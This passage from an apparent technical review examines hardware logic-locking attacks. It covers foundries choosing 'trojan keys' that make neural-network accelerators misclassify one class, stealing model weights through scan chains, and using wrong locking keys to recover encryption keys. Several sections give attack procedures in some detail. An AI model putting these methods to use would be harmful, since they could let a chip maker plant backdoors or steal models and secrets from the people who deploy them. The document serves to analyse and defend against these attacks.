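| 2.5 | 2 to 3 | C wins | B wins, 9 to 7 |
| 5 | 4.5 to 5.5 | B wins if $v$ is at most 5.5 | D wins |

With $k=5.5$, the neuron adds $0.4 \times 20 = 8$ to B's score, and the chip classifies every picture of class C as B. With $k=9$, the chip behaves as if it had the correct key, because neither class produces values near 9. With $k=2.5$, the backdoor affects class D instead. The foundry can thus choose which class the chip misclassifies without changing any weight.

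The size of the error can't be chosen, because it depends on the gates of the lock. If the corrupted neuron output 8 instead of 20, B would reach only 5.2 and C would still win. *FLARE* (2026), a paper on finding faulty units in accelerators, notes that errors in the highest-order bits can seriously reduce accuracy, while errors in the lowest-order bits often have a negligible effect. In the example, flipping the bit worth 16 raises the neuron's output from 5.5 to 21.5, enough for B to win. Flipping the bit worth one quarter raises the output only to 5.75 and adds just 0.1 to B's score.

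### How the search works

In general, let $g$ be the function that the lock applies to a neuron's output. The locked neuron computes

$$x_i^{(l)} = g\!\left(f\!\left(\sum_j w_{ij}^{(l)}\, x_j^{(l-1)} + b_i^{(l)}\right);\, k\right), \qquad g(v;k^*) = v \ \text{ for every } v.$$

A designer could lock the neuron's multiplier instead, in which case $g$ applies to each product $w_{ij}^{(l)} x_j^{(l-1)}$ before the sum. Xu and colleagues present both versions but put the lock after the nonlinear function in their tests. The foundry can work out $g$ from the netlist without the correct key.

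The foundry then takes a set of pictures $U$ and changes the labels of those in the trigger class. For a targeted attack, it gives them all the label of the class it wants them to end up in. For an untargeted attack it assigns wrong labels at random. It looks for the key that makes the network agree best with the altered labels. Write $p_c(u;k)$ for the probability that the network assigns to class $c$ on picture $u$ with key $k$. The network gets these probabilities by taking the exponential of each class's score and dividing by the sum over all classes. Averaged over the pictures, the loss is

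$$\mathcal{L}(k) = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \log p_{y'(u)}(u;k), \qquad k_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_k \mathcal{L}(k),$$

where $y'(u)$ is the label after any change and $k_{\text{adv}}$ is the trojan key. Take a picture of class C with $v=5.5$, relabelled as B, and ignore all classes except these two. With $k=9$, B scores 4.2 against 6 for C, which gives B a probability of 14% and a loss of 1.95. With $k=5.5$, B's probability is 98% and the loss is 0.02.

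Ordinary training lowers a loss by adjusting weights. It uses backpropagation, a method of calculating how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that helps. The same calculation works for any other number in the network, including $k$. For one locked neuron and one picture, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dk} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{(l)}} \cdot \frac{\partial g}{\partial k}.$$

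The first factor is how the neuron's output affects the loss, and the second is how the key affects that output. The foundry keeps every weight fixed and adjusts only $k$. Li and colleagues learned HPNN keys in much the same way, but optimized them to produce correct answers.

Earlier attacks also used gradients to plan a backdoor. *TBT* (2019) describes one that ranks neurons by their influence on a chosen class, then flips selected bits of the network's weights in memory. That attacker can pick the most useful neurons, whereas with a trojan key the designer has already picked the neuron by deciding where to put the lock.

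Gradient search doesn't work directly on real locks. In the example, moving $k$ from 9 to 8.9 changes nothing, so the slope is zero and gives the search no direction. The search therefore has to use a smoothed version of $g$ and convert the result back into key bits. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they did either step.

Gradients may be unnecessary when only one neuron is locked. Accelerators often use numbers with few bits, such as the 8-bit inputs and weights in *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* (2026), a study of faults in networks for spacecraft. An 8-bit value has only 256 positions for an error. An Anti-SAT lock on that value has 65,536 keys, but half of the key bits determine the position, so many keys do exactly the same thing. Xu and colleagues describe the size of the key space as one of the attack's two main difficulties, along with choosing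 a suitable trigger. The key space is a major difficulty when many neurons have separate keys, but much less so for the single locked neuron in their tests.

### Pictures of the trigger class

Xu and colleagues say that their attacker has no training data, but the search needs pictures of the trigger class. The two are compatible because a foundry without the original training set can still photograph stop signs. If its pictures have no labels, it could run them through the oracle and use the outputs instead.

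The paper is less clear about whether the search also uses pictures of other classes. Its formula covers the network's inputs in general and replaces the labels only for trigger inputs, so other pictures would keep their true labels. But the step-by-step description mentions training only on the trigger class and its new labels.

Suppose the example had another class, E, that also gave the neuron values from 5 to 6. A search that used only pictures of class C would choose $k=5.5$ even if this key ruined class E as well, because the loss would not depend on pictures of E. If the search included those pictures, that key would have a higher loss, and the foundry might choose a different key or trigger class. If Xu and colleagues used only trigger pictures, their search did nothing to limit the damage to other classes. The damage in their tests would then have been limited because the simulated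 lock was narrow and because of how the chosen neurons happened to respond.

A careful foundry would want pictures of every class anyway, to check the chip before selling it. These are easy to get for traffic signs but hard to get for a face recogniser trained on one company's staff.

### Can scan access replace the weights?

The paper also argues that the attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights, because they stay fixed during the search. The attacker can supposedly apply a key and observe every neuron's inputs and outputs through the oracle's scan chain.

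This doesn't follow. Backpropagation leaves fixed weights unchanged, but it still multiplies by them. In the example, raising the locked neuron's output by 1 raises B's score by 0.4, which is a weight. In a deeper network, the factor $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_i^{(l)}$ depends on every weight between the locked neuron and the output. Watching the neurons' outputs during normal operation doesn't directly reveal any of these weights.

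Applying a key to the oracle is also difficult in practice because the oracle holds the correct key in tamper-proof memory. The foundry could instead use one of its extra chips, provided it can load the network there. Or, since it knows $g$, it could calculate the locked neuron's output in software and use the oracle's scan chain to write the corrupted value into the register that holds that output. The oracle would then finish the calculation, and the foundry would see the effect on the scores. If the foundry wrote 5 and then 6, B's score would go from 4.0 to 4.4. Scan access could therefore supply the gradient, but the foundry would still need the influence of the weights, which it would obtain by measurement.

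A foundry with this much access could simply steal the weights. Potluri and Aysu (2021) showed how in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, even when the attacker can read only the neurons' outputs. The attacker finds an input at which a neuron is clearly active, changes one number in that input slightly, and calculates the weight by dividing the change in the neuron's output by the change in the input. For later layers, the attacker looks for inputs that activate only one neuron in the previous layer, so that its effect doesn't mix with those of other neurons. In simulation, the attack took roughly 43,000 queries on a network with about 100,000 weights and recovered them almost exactly.

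That method often failed on deeper networks because the software couldn't find inputs that activated a single neuron. In *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Jiang, Potluri and Ho instead used random inputs and recorded the outputs of every layer. If the nonlinear function is reversible, a neuron's output reveals its weighted sum, so each query gives one linear equation for that neuron's weights and bias. A neuron with 784 inputs has 785 unknowns, so 785 suitable queries are enough, and the same queries work for every neuron in the network.

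Jiang and colleagues tried this on 14 small networks that recognise digits. Copying each network took between 785 and 2,049 queries, and the copies classified as accurately as the originals. One of the deepest networks took 785 queries, compared with 561,354 for the earlier method, whose copy was right only 11% of the time. As in the trojan-key attack, the attacker had no training data.

These are simulations of fully connected networks with high-precision numbers, and both attacks assume that the thief knows the network's architecture. Jiang and colleagues used the sigmoid function, which is reversible, and left ReLU for later work. ReLU turns every negative total into zero, so zero outputs would give no equation, but positive outputs would still reveal the total exactly. Rounding to eight bits would make the recovered weights less exact, but a trojan key probably doesn't need much precision,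 since B wins by 10 to 6 in the example.

The thief may not need to know the architecture in advance, either. According to NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* (2024), a team that included Aysu stole a model without hacking into the device it ran on or knowing its software or architecture beforehand. Reading the weights could be even easier if the accelerator keeps them unencrypted in a separate memory chip.

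The attacker can probably start without the weights, but will end up with either a copy of them or measurements that serve the same purpose. With a copy, the foundry can run the whole search in software and needs the oracle only for the theft. In that case, it must steal the model before the attack can begin.

This argument depends on access to the scan chain. Liu and colleagues say that research on locking generally assumes the attacker can't place probes inside an unlocked chip, because shielding can prevent it, so the scan chain is the only standard way to see a neuron's values. Potluri and Aysu point out that test companies have this access and that debug ports may stay active after deployment for testing in the field. They also list defenses from encryption chips that might stop their attack. One is to lock the scan chain itself, by adding key gates to it or rearranging its segments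 according to a key, but *ScanSAT* (2019) describes an attack that unlocks such chains. A design house could make both the theft and the search much harder by permanently disabling scan access.

### Can one neuron single out one class?

In the example each class has its own range of values, but neurons in trained networks rarely separate classes this cleanly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, explains that single neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A trojan key needs a range of values that one class produces often and the others seldom do, which a neuron can have even if it responds to more than one class.

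The evidence on such ranges is mixed. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports an inspection of 128 randomly chosen units in image networks. About 85% responded to unrelated concepts across their full range of outputs. The other 15% or so responded to related concepts at every level of output.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded the outputs of neurons in four language models while the models read texts on different subjects. In the neurons most strongly linked to a subject, each subject tended to have its own range of values with limited overlap, which is useful to an attacker. They then altered such neurons only when the output fell within one subject's range, which is close to what a trojan key does. This harmed performance on the other subjects by up to 25 percentage points less than blanking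 the neurons completely.

But Haider and colleagues chose neurons that mattered for the subject and altered many at once. The ranges overlapped most in the neurons least linked to a subject, and in GPT-2 the subjects separated clearly only from about the fifth or sixth layer onwards. A foundry has to work with whichever neuron the designer locked. It can search for the class that this neuron separates best, but that may not be the class it wants to target. ReLU adds another restriction because it outputs exactly 0 for every picture the neuron doesn't respond to. The lock can't distinguish classes that share this output, so no key can affect just one of them.

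*HAMLOCK*, an attack that combines a slightly altered model with a hardware trojan, avoids this problem by tuning a few neurons to give uniquely high values when the trigger is present. The trojan-key attacker has to find such values among those the model already produces.

The number of values a wrong key corrupts also matters. Xu and colleagues simulated a lock that corrupts a small set of neighbouring values, and they name SARLock, Anti-SAT and SFLL among the designs they have in mind. As published, SARLock and Anti-SAT corrupt a single value per wrong key. SFLL-HD corrupts several, but they aren't neighbours. For example, the four-bit numbers that differ from 5 (0101) in one bit are 1, 4, 7 and 13.

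Suppose the neuron in the example stores its output in 8 bits and covers the range from 0 to 16. Class C then takes up about 16 of the 256 possible values. If the pictures in class C are spread evenly over these values, an error on a single value affects about one in 16 of them. A lock could cause errors on all 16 values by ignoring the last four bits of the output. But this leaves only 16 positions for the error, so the SAT attack would need about 15 queries to break a SARLock of this kind.

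This is the trade-off between error rate and security that Liu and colleagues proved for locks in general. A lock narrow enough to resist the SAT attack may be too narrow to make a good backdoor, unless the trigger class occupies a tiny fraction of the numbers the circuit can hold. If it occupied a millionth of them, the SAT attack could still need about a million queries to break a lock covering the whole class. Xu and colleagues justify their simulated lock by its resistance to the SAT attack, but they don't report how many queries it would withstand.

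### What happens if the network or its placement changes?

A trojan key works for one set of weights. If the owner retrains the network and inputs from class C now produce values from 3 to 4 at the locked neuron, a key at 5.5 no longer affects that class. The same key might affect a different class or none. Brief fine-tuning might shift the values too little to matter, whereas training from scratch could give the neuron a different role. Xu and colleagues don't test either case.

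With ReLU, the owner wouldn't have to retrain. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a neuron, and halving its outgoing weights, leaves the network's answers unchanged. In the example, class C would then give values from 10 to 12, so the error at 5.5 would miss it. The error would still hit some pictures of class D, whose values would now run from 4 to 6. But with the neuron's weight to B halved to 0.2, the error would add only 4 to B's score, and D would win 7 to 5.

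The key also depends on which neurons run on the locked hardware. In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) simulated an accelerator modelled on Google's TPU, with a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-accumulate units. One of their test networks, a speech recognizer, has three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each, so the grid's first column computes eight neurons in each of these layers, 24 in all.

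If a lock corrupted the results of that column, the key would create an error at the same position for all 24 neurons. A value of 5.5 might indicate class C in one neuron and class D in another. More neurons therefore give the foundry more chances to affect the trigger class, but also more ways to harm the other classes. Zhang and colleagues found that four faulty units out of about 65,000 in shared hardware reduced the accuracy of the speech network from 74.13% to 39.69%. Those faults could corrupt any calculation on the affected unit, often in the high-order bits, whereas a wrong key for a point-function lock corrupts only certain values.

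An owner can swap two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, without changing the network's answers. The locked hardware then runs a different neuron, for which the trojan key is just another wrong key. This could also happen by accident, for instance if a new version of the software that prepares networks for the chip places neurons differently. Placement also varies between chips. *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance* notes that each accelerator moves and reuses data in its own way, so the same fault can have different effects on different designs.

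Research on ordinary faults offers stronger remedies. *Migrate Computation, Not Data* (2026) deals with chips that imitate spiking neurons, where a permanent fault in a computing unit affects every neuron assigned to it. The paper proposes moving those neurons' calculations to another unit. Zhang and colleagues bypass faulty units and retrain the network without them. Even with half the units faulty, accuracy fell by at most 8 percentage points on their three networks, and retraining took at most about an hour. But both methods require knowing which unit is faulty, and a chip with a trojan key may show no fault until it receives a picture from the trigger class.

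An owner who doesn't know where the fault is could probably still defeat a key chosen for the original arrangement by randomly reordering or rescaling the neurons before loading the network, although nobody appears to have tested this. It wouldn't help a buyer whose chip comes with the network already loaded and no way to change it. A cheap camera that never receives an update is therefore a better target than an accelerator in a data centre, where the owner replaces the networks regularly.

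## What the trojan-key experiments measured and left untested

Xu and colleagues tested their attack entirely in software, simulating three accelerators in PyTorch, a common neural-network library. One ran a small fully connected network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The others ran ResNet18 and ResNeXt29, two image networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In each accelerator they locked a single hardware neuron, which executed one randomly chosen neuron of the network. A wrong key caused a large error on a small band of neighbouring output values.

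The researchers picked classes 1 and 6 at random as trigger classes and searched for a trojan key for each. These classes are the digits 1 and 6 in MNIST, and cars and frogs in CIFAR10's usual numbering.

### Making the chip fail on one class

For the untargeted attack, the table gives the change in accuracy compared with an unlocked accelerator, in percentage points.

| Network and trigger class | Trigger class | Average of the other nine classes | Largest fall in another class |
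|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digit 1 | −37.4 | −3.1 | −22.0 (digit 9) |
| Small network, digit 6 | −41.9 | +0.1 | −7.4 (digit 8) |
| ResNet18, cars | −50.6 | −2.4 | −7.5 (trucks) |
| ResNet18, frogs | −65.0 | −1.5 | −4.9 (deer) |
| ResNeXt29, cars | −69.5 | −1.7 | −5.0 (trucks) |
| ResNeXt29, frogs | −78.6 | −1.7 | −5.9 (cats) |

The paper's headline result is that a trojan key lowered accuracy by 74% for the trigger class and by 1.7% for other classes. These figures are percentage points averaged over two keys. For ResNeXt29, trigger-class accuracy fell by 69.5 points with one key and 78.6 with the other, an average of 74.05. The changes in the other classes total −15.0 points for the car key and −15.5 for the frog key, an average of −1.69 over the 18 changes.

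Some keys had large side effects that the averages don't show, especially in the small network. The key aimed at digit 1 also lowered accuracy on digit 9 by 22 points, more than half the drop on digit 1 itself. The key aimed at digit 6 raised accuracy on digit 9 by 14.3 points, which cancelled the losses on digits 2 and 8 and made the average look harmless. A key that makes the network label more unclear images as 9 could have this effect, because it would correct some nines that the network had been getting wrong.

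A rise of 14.3 points is possible only if the unlocked network recognised at most 85.7% of nines. That is poor for MNIST, on which the simple network in Li and colleagues' tests of HPNN got 98.1% of all digits right. The small network in the trojan-key experiments may therefore have been unusually easy to disrupt.

On CIFAR10, the side effects fell mostly on classes that resemble the trigger. With ResNeXt29, airplanes, ships and trucks account for 11.3 of the 15.0 points that the other classes lost under the car key. Other animals account for 14.6 of the 15.5 points lost under the frog key. ResNet18 shows the same pattern. A key aimed at one traffic sign would probably also affect signs that look like it, which might matter more to a driver than the average effect over all signs.

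Each CIFAR10 key also lowered the network's overall accuracy by 7.3 to 9.4 points, because the trigger class makes up a tenth of the test images. Anyone with a labelled test set could notice this drop. The poisoned face-recognition networks that Chen and colleagues built lost less than half a point of accuracy.

### Choosing the wrong answer

Xu and colleagues tested the targeted attack only on ResNet18, trying to make it classify cars and frogs as airplanes (class 0) or trucks (class 9). The table compares how often the network gave the intended wrong answer with a targeted key and with the earlier untargeted key.

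| Intended mistake | Untargeted key | Targeted key | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars as airplanes | 4.4% | 4.5% | +0.1 |
| Cars as trucks | 12.6% | 14.5% | +1.9 |
| Frogs as airplanes | 6.0% | 5.9% | −0.1 |
| Frogs as trucks | 5.6% | 8.3% | +2.7 |

The average gain is 1.15 points. CIFAR10's test set has 1,000 pictures per class, so one picture is 0.1 points. The key meant to turn frogs into airplanes made the answer "truck" 1.7 points more likely and "airplane" slightly less likely. "Truck" was the most common wrong answer for cars with every key, including the one aimed at airplanes.

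Xu and colleagues explain that the attacker controls when the error occurs but not its size. Its direction is also fixed. In the invented example from the previous section, the locked neuron feeds only class B, so no key could make the chip answer A. A key can only determine which pictures trigger the error. The results fit this, because no answer's share changed by more than three points when the attacker switched from an untargeted key to a targeted one. The search may have kept finding nearly the same key.

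The wrong answers were also spread across many classes. With the untargeted key, ResNet18 still recognised 47.3% of cars, and it labelled the others as trucks (12.6%), frogs (9.6%), ships (9.0%) and other classes. It mistook frogs for cats, birds, deer or dogs. The usual account of a neural trojan, in which one neuron responds so strongly that it forces a particular answer, would predict one dominant mistake. It seems more likely that the error weakened the evidence for the right class and let whichever class came second win. If so, the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives, because that depends on the picture.

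### Several neurons on one locked unit

Real accelerators reuse their hardware, so Xu and colleagues repeated the untargeted attack with more than one model neuron on the locked unit. They used up to two for the small network, and one, three or five for the image networks. All the neurons shared one key. In the small network, adding a second neuron caused more mistakes on classes other than the trigger class. With ResNeXt29, accuracy fell by 74 points on the trigger class and 1.7 points on the others, however many neurons shared the unit.

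They conclude that the attack remains effective on larger models, which are more likely to share hardware. But adding four neurons may have left the result unchanged because those neurons had little influence or rarely produced values in the corrupted band. The test is therefore no evidence that sharing helps the attacker. Five neurons is also far fewer than the 24 per column in Zhang and colleagues' simulated accelerator.

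### How strong the evidence is

Xu and colleagues chose the trigger classes and neurons at random, and the search still found a damaging key in all six cases, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on a carefully picked example. How typical the effect sizes are is less clear, because they report only one result per case and no spread across neurons. They also don't report which layer the locked neurons were in. A foundry can't choose the locked neuron, so it would need to know how often a random one is good enough.

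The trojan-key experiments also give no results for random wrong keys, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the search. If one random key in ten ruined accuracy on some class, a foundry could try a few dozen and choose the best. It would need the search only if such keys were much rarer.

Xu and colleagues also don't report the size of the error, which they describe only as high, the width of the corrupted band or the length of the key. The size of the error probably matters a great deal. In Li and colleagues' tests, random HPNN keys reversed the signs of about 98 neurons but lowered a similar ResNet's accuracy by only 0.3 points, while in the trojan-key tests one neuron lowered ResNet18's overall accuracy by more than seven. A deliberately chosen key should do more harm than a random one, but the size of the error may also explain some of the difference, because a sign reversal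 can't increase a value's magnitude, whereas a simulated lock can add whatever error the programmer specifies. On a chip that stores each value in eight bits, the largest number the format can hold would limit the error.

The accuracy figures set a lower limit on the width of the band. An error can change the network's answer only for pictures that trigger it, so the frog key for ResNeXt29 must have corrupted the neuron's output for at least 78.6% of frog pictures. A lock that corrupts a single value per wrong key, as SARLock does, could do this only if most frog pictures gave the neuron exactly the same value.

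Michael Zuzak, one of the paper's four authors, had also worked on the study by Liu and colleagues, which suggests the opposite. In that study, SFLL visibly harmed the most error-tolerant networks only when it was weak against the SAT attack. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues locked a processor's multiplier and weren't looking for keys that harm one class. But a lock that resists the SAT attack and also allows falls of 70 points would be surprising, and Xu and colleagues didn't run the SAT attack on theirs. Measuring both the harm from the worst trojan key and the number of queries the SAT attack needs, for bands of different widths, would settle the question without making a chip.

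The search ran in PyTorch, where backpropagation has direct access to the weights, and no part of the experiment involved a netlist or a physical chip. The experiment therefore didn't test the claim that an attacker could do the same search through a scan chain. By comparison, *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes an accelerator trojan that worked on a PYNQ-Z1, a board with a reprogrammable chip. That trojan used added circuitry and no lock.

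Xu and colleagues acknowledge three limits. The backdoor is fairly conspicuous because its trigger is an entire class of inputs, and they suggest looking for keys that react to a feature found in only a few inputs. They tested only one style of lock, and other styles spread their errors differently. Their networks were also shallow compared with the leading models of 2023.

### Work since 2023

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated or directly extended these experiments, or published a defence specifically against trojan keys. Zuzak's project page, *Design Space Modeling for Logic Obfuscation to Enable System-Wide Security*, lists four other publications up to 2025, but none of their titles suggests further work on the subject. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites the attack only in a list of threats to accelerators.

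The closest later work concerns leaked secrets rather than wrong classifications. In *Exploiting the Lock*, Reimann, Madhukumar Variyar and colleagues (2024) tested wrong keys on the MiG-V, which they describe as the first commercial processor with logic locking. It has XOR and XNOR key gates and a 1,024-bit key. They flipped each key bit in turn and ran four cryptographic programs with each resulting wrong key. About 64% of these keys stopped communication with the chip. Another 87 changed the programs' output, and two of them made the ChaCha encryption program reveal half or all of its encryption key.

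In the worse case, the wrong bit made the processor run AND when the program called for OR. ChaCha scrambles data partly by rotating numbers. To rotate a number, it shifts one copy left and another right, then combines them with OR. For example, rotating 11010010 by four places combines 00100000 and 00001101 into 00101101. With AND, the result is 00000000, because the two copies have no 1s in the same place. Most of the scrambling then disappears, and if the program encrypts a message made only of zeros, it outputs the first half of the encryption key unchanged and the second half doubled.

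The processor still started normally with this key. This is the best evidence so far that a physical chip can run with a wrong key and fail in a way that helps an attacker. But only two of the 1,024 keys leaked anything, and the researchers found them by checking altered outputs by hand. Their attacker must also change the key in a chip that already holds the correct one, which is harder than a foundry loading a key into its own extra chips. To show that this was possible, they built the processor on a reprogrammable chip with a hardware trojan that swaps the keys while the processor runs.

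Reimann, Rezunov and colleagues (2025) automated the search with factory test software in *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality*. They marked each secret bit in five cryptographic circuits and used the software to look for a locking key that would carry it to an output. None of the bits could leak before locking. Changing only the locking key exposed up to 73.83% of an encryption key with EPIC's XOR and XNOR gates, and up to 25% with D-MUX, a lock made of multiplexers. ASSURE, which locks the source code, was fairly resistant to changes in the locking key alone, but it leaked up to 100% when the attacker also controlled the circuit's other inputs.

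The experiments used 1,000 locked versions of each circuit for every EPIC and D-MUX setting. For the XTEA cipher with many EPIC key gates, every version had keys that leaked secret bits, and each exposed at least 20 of the 128. The true numbers may be higher, because the software had ten seconds per test and undecided cases counted as safe.

This partly answers the question about other families of locks, because it shows that they can have harmful wrong keys too, not just point-function locks. It doesn't show that those families allow a backdoor in a neural network. Whether a secret bit reaches an output is a yes-or-no property of the circuit, but a trojan key's effect also depends on the network's weights and input images.

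Reimann, Rezunov and colleagues suggest checking a locked circuit for leaks and locking it again if the check finds any. An accelerator's designer could similarly search for trojan keys before sending the design to the foundry, and move the lock if the search found one. That would be practical for a chip built to run one known network, but the designer of a general-purpose accelerator can't test networks that don't exist yet.

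### What larger networks might change

The average fall in the trigger class was 40, 58 and 74 points in the three networks tested, in the order the paper lists them. These figures don't establish a trend, because each depends on one or a few random neurons and the smallest network had a different task. Xu and colleagues expect a single neuron to matter less in a larger network. They also expect each hardware neuron to execute many more model neurons, which would complicate the search but might allow more elaborate backdoors.

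The benefit to the attacker is doubtful if all those neurons share one key, because the attacker can't adjust one neuron's error without changing the others' errors. More locked units with separate keys would give the attacker more control and could make targeted attacks possible, since the attacker could combine errors that push towards different answers.

The backdoor would be harder to notice in a model with more classes. Misclassifying every input from one class lowers overall accuracy by up to ten points when there are ten classes, but by at most 0.1 points when there are 1,000. The main sign of the backdoor would then be lower accuracy on the other classes. An average loss of 1.7 points across the other 999 would lower overall accuracy more than losing the trigger class would. Such side effects would probably also be harder to avoid than with ten classes, because more classes would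 share any band of the neuron's values.

Large language models are harder to judge. They can lose whole layers with little effect, which suggests that one wrong neuron would usually go unnoticed, though an error affecting one of the few outlier values they depend on could matter more. They also have no small set of image classes from which a foundry could choose a trigger, so it would have to target something like a subject or a type of request. The foundry might also struggle to tell whether a key had worked, since a damaged answer can be wrong in many ways.

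## Two related misuses of locks: faults in encryption chips and hidden trojan circuits

The wrong keys that Reimann and colleagues found made a chip send secret bits directly to its output. An attacker can also calculate a secret from outputs that merely look scrambled. In *Locking-Enabled Security Analysis of Cryptographic Circuits* (2024), which extends a 2023 conference paper from the University of Stuttgart, Upadhyaya, Gay and Polian loaded wrong locking keys into simulated encryption circuits and worked out the encryption key from the resulting errors. In *TroLL* (2023, revised 2025), Liu, Jayasena and colleagues reused part of a lock as a hardware trojan that works even in a chip with no lock.

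### Faults without a laser

An encryption chip stores a secret encryption key, separate from its locking key. Someone with the chip can usually choose messages and read the encrypted results, but can't read the encryption key. In a fault attack, this person disturbs the chip while it encrypts, for example by lowering its voltage or aiming a laser at it, and compares the faulty result with the correct one.

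Such equipment is imprecise and may hit the wrong part of the circuit or nothing at all. A wrong locking key changes the same wires every time, and it doesn't trigger sensors for abnormal voltage or light because the chip is running under normal conditions. But the attacker can only use it to disturb places where the designer put part of the lock.

An invented three-bit cipher shows how the comparison works. In the cipher's last step, the chip looks up an internal value $x$ in a public table $T$ and XORs the entry with the secret encryption key $s$, so the output is $c = T(x) \oplus s$. The attacker knows neither $x$ nor $s$.

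| $x$ | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T(x)$ | 000 | 001 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 | 010 |

With the correct locking key, the chip outputs 101 for some message. The attacker then encrypts the same message with a wrong locking key that flips the last bit of $x$, and the output is 110. XORing the two outputs cancels $s$ and leaves 011, the difference between two table entries. Among pairs of inputs that differ only in the last bit, only 100 and 101 have entries with this difference. So $x$ is one of these two, and $s$ is either 000 or 011.

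A second wrong key flips the middle bit of $x$ and gives the output 001. This differs from the correct output by 100, which is possible only if $x$ is 101 or 111. Only 101 fits both faulty outputs, so $s$ is 011, the only one of the eight possible encryption keys that remains.

A real cipher repeats such steps over many rounds, so the attacker leaves the calculation to a SAT solver. Write $E(p,s,k)$ for the output of the locked circuit with message $p$, encryption key $s$ and locking key $k$. The attacker encrypts one message with several locking keys and asks the solver for an $s$ that satisfies

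$$E(p,s,k_1)=c_1 \quad\text{and}\quad E(p,s,k_2)=c_2 \quad\text{and so on.}$$

The attacker here knows all the locking keys, and may even have the correct one legitimately, whereas the SAT attack on locks is used to find an unknown key.

A wrong key can also weaken the cipher. Upadhyaya and colleagues used four key gates to lock the substitution table of PRESENT, a cipher for small devices, and tried all 16 keys. The table normally returns 16 different values, but with the worst key it returned only two. They put this damaged table in four of the 16 positions in one late round and ran a fault attack. The attack succeeded every time, in 93 minutes on average, whereas it had never succeeded within five hours on the intact cipher. They concede that a real lock is unlikely to have its key gates in exactly these places.

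### How often the attack succeeded

Upadhyaya and colleagues call the version that uses only wrong keys "locking-enabled differential analysis". They tested it on the lightweight ciphers PRESENT and LED and on a reduced version of AES with 64-bit blocks. Each circuit had a 64-bit locking key, and the wrong keys were random. The table shows how many of 30 attempts recovered the encryption key within five hours.

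| Cipher | Wrong keys per attempt | XOR/XNOR gates | AND/OR gates | Anti-SAT | SFLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRESENT | 10 | 57% | 77% | 87% | 0% |
| LED | 2 | 37% | 27% | 53% | 0% |
| Reduced AES | 2 | 43% | 70% | 73% | 0% |

An attacker who fails can load other wrong keys and try again, so even a 27% success rate is a serious weakness. Some random keys fail because two wrong bits can cancel each other's effect. When the researchers instead picked wrong keys that disturbed a late round of LED, every attempt succeeded. Random wrong keys never broke full AES with a 128-bit encryption key.

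The second version, locking-enabled differential fault analysis, combines a wrong locking key with a conventional physical fault. With five faults, the solver took an average of 23 minutes to find a PRESENT key when there was no lock, and about one second with a wrong key for a 128-bit XOR/XNOR lock. For full AES with two faults, a wrong 128-bit Anti-SAT key reduced the average from 4.4 hours to 58 minutes. Across all the ciphers, locks and key lengths, wrong keys made the attack faster in 90 of 92 comparisons.

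These comparisons use a circuit with no lock as the baseline and lack a control, which would be the same locked circuit with its correct key. Preparing the circuits for locking also changed them in other ways, and the formulas for the locked circuits had 4% to 11% fewer clauses. These differences could explain some of the smaller gains, but they are unlikely to explain a speed-up of more than a thousandfold.

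The Anti-SAT results are harder to explain. A 64-bit Anti-SAT key covers 32 input bits, so a random wrong key for the published design should cause an error on only one input pattern in 4.3 billion. Two or even ten encryptions of one message would almost certainly all be correct, leaving the attacker no faulty output to compare.

Upadhyaya and colleagues suggest that the lock creates a shortcut. Some of the 32 wires feeding it carry bits of the encryption key, and in LED the path through the lock has only 67 gates, compared with about 26,000 in the cipher. Anti-SAT in effect compares these wires with the loaded locking key, so each wrong locking key is a guess at the encryption key bits. An error in the output means the guess was right, but a random guess would be right only once in 4.3 billion tries.

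They did find that the attack got faster when more secret bits fed the lock. On LED with a 128-bit Anti-SAT key, it took 33 minutes with 15 such bits and 23 seconds with 57. With 64 such bits, it broke full AES in under two and a half hours. They suppose that the solver recovers these bits easily and finds the others by trial and error. For AES that would leave 64 bits, and four processor cores could not try anywhere near all $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations in that time. The software that inserted the locks may instead have produced a version of Anti-SAT that corrupts many more inputs than the original design. They don't report how often a wrong key changed the output, which would show whether it did.

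### Countermeasures for encryption circuits

The main remedy is to keep encryption-key bits out of the lock's inputs. Upadhyaya and colleagues changed the locking software so that Anti-SAT and SFLL took their inputs only from the message and wires inside the cipher. The attack then always failed against SFLL. It succeeded against Anti-SAT in at most 17% of attempts, and never on full AES.

This doesn't help with ordinary key gates, which disturb the cipher directly. For those, the researchers advise leaving the last three or four rounds unlocked, but they didn't test this. They also suggest that future locks could detect when somebody uses wrong keys for a long time, just as some chips already detect tampering.

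They conclude more broadly that logic locking isn't safe in encryption circuits. A designer could instead lock the rest of a chip and leave the cipher unlocked. AES and PRESENT are public designs anyway, so a lock on the cipher protects only a particular implementation.

Part of their case concerns power consumption, which can reveal what a chip is calculating. They ran AES on a reprogrammable chip and compared 50,000 power measurements taken with fixed inputs against 50,000 taken with random ones. The two sets differed much more when the circuit was locked. But in the locked circuits, the random measurements also used random locking keys, while the fixed ones all used the same key. Some of the extra difference may therefore come from the changing locking key rather than from leakage of the secret.

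### Who could load the wrong keys?

The fault attack requires someone to switch locking keys on a chip that already holds a secret. Upadhyaya and colleagues assume this is easy because, in their model, the locking key is an ordinary input that every legitimate user must supply. Most work on locking instead assumes that the key is stored in tamper-proof memory.

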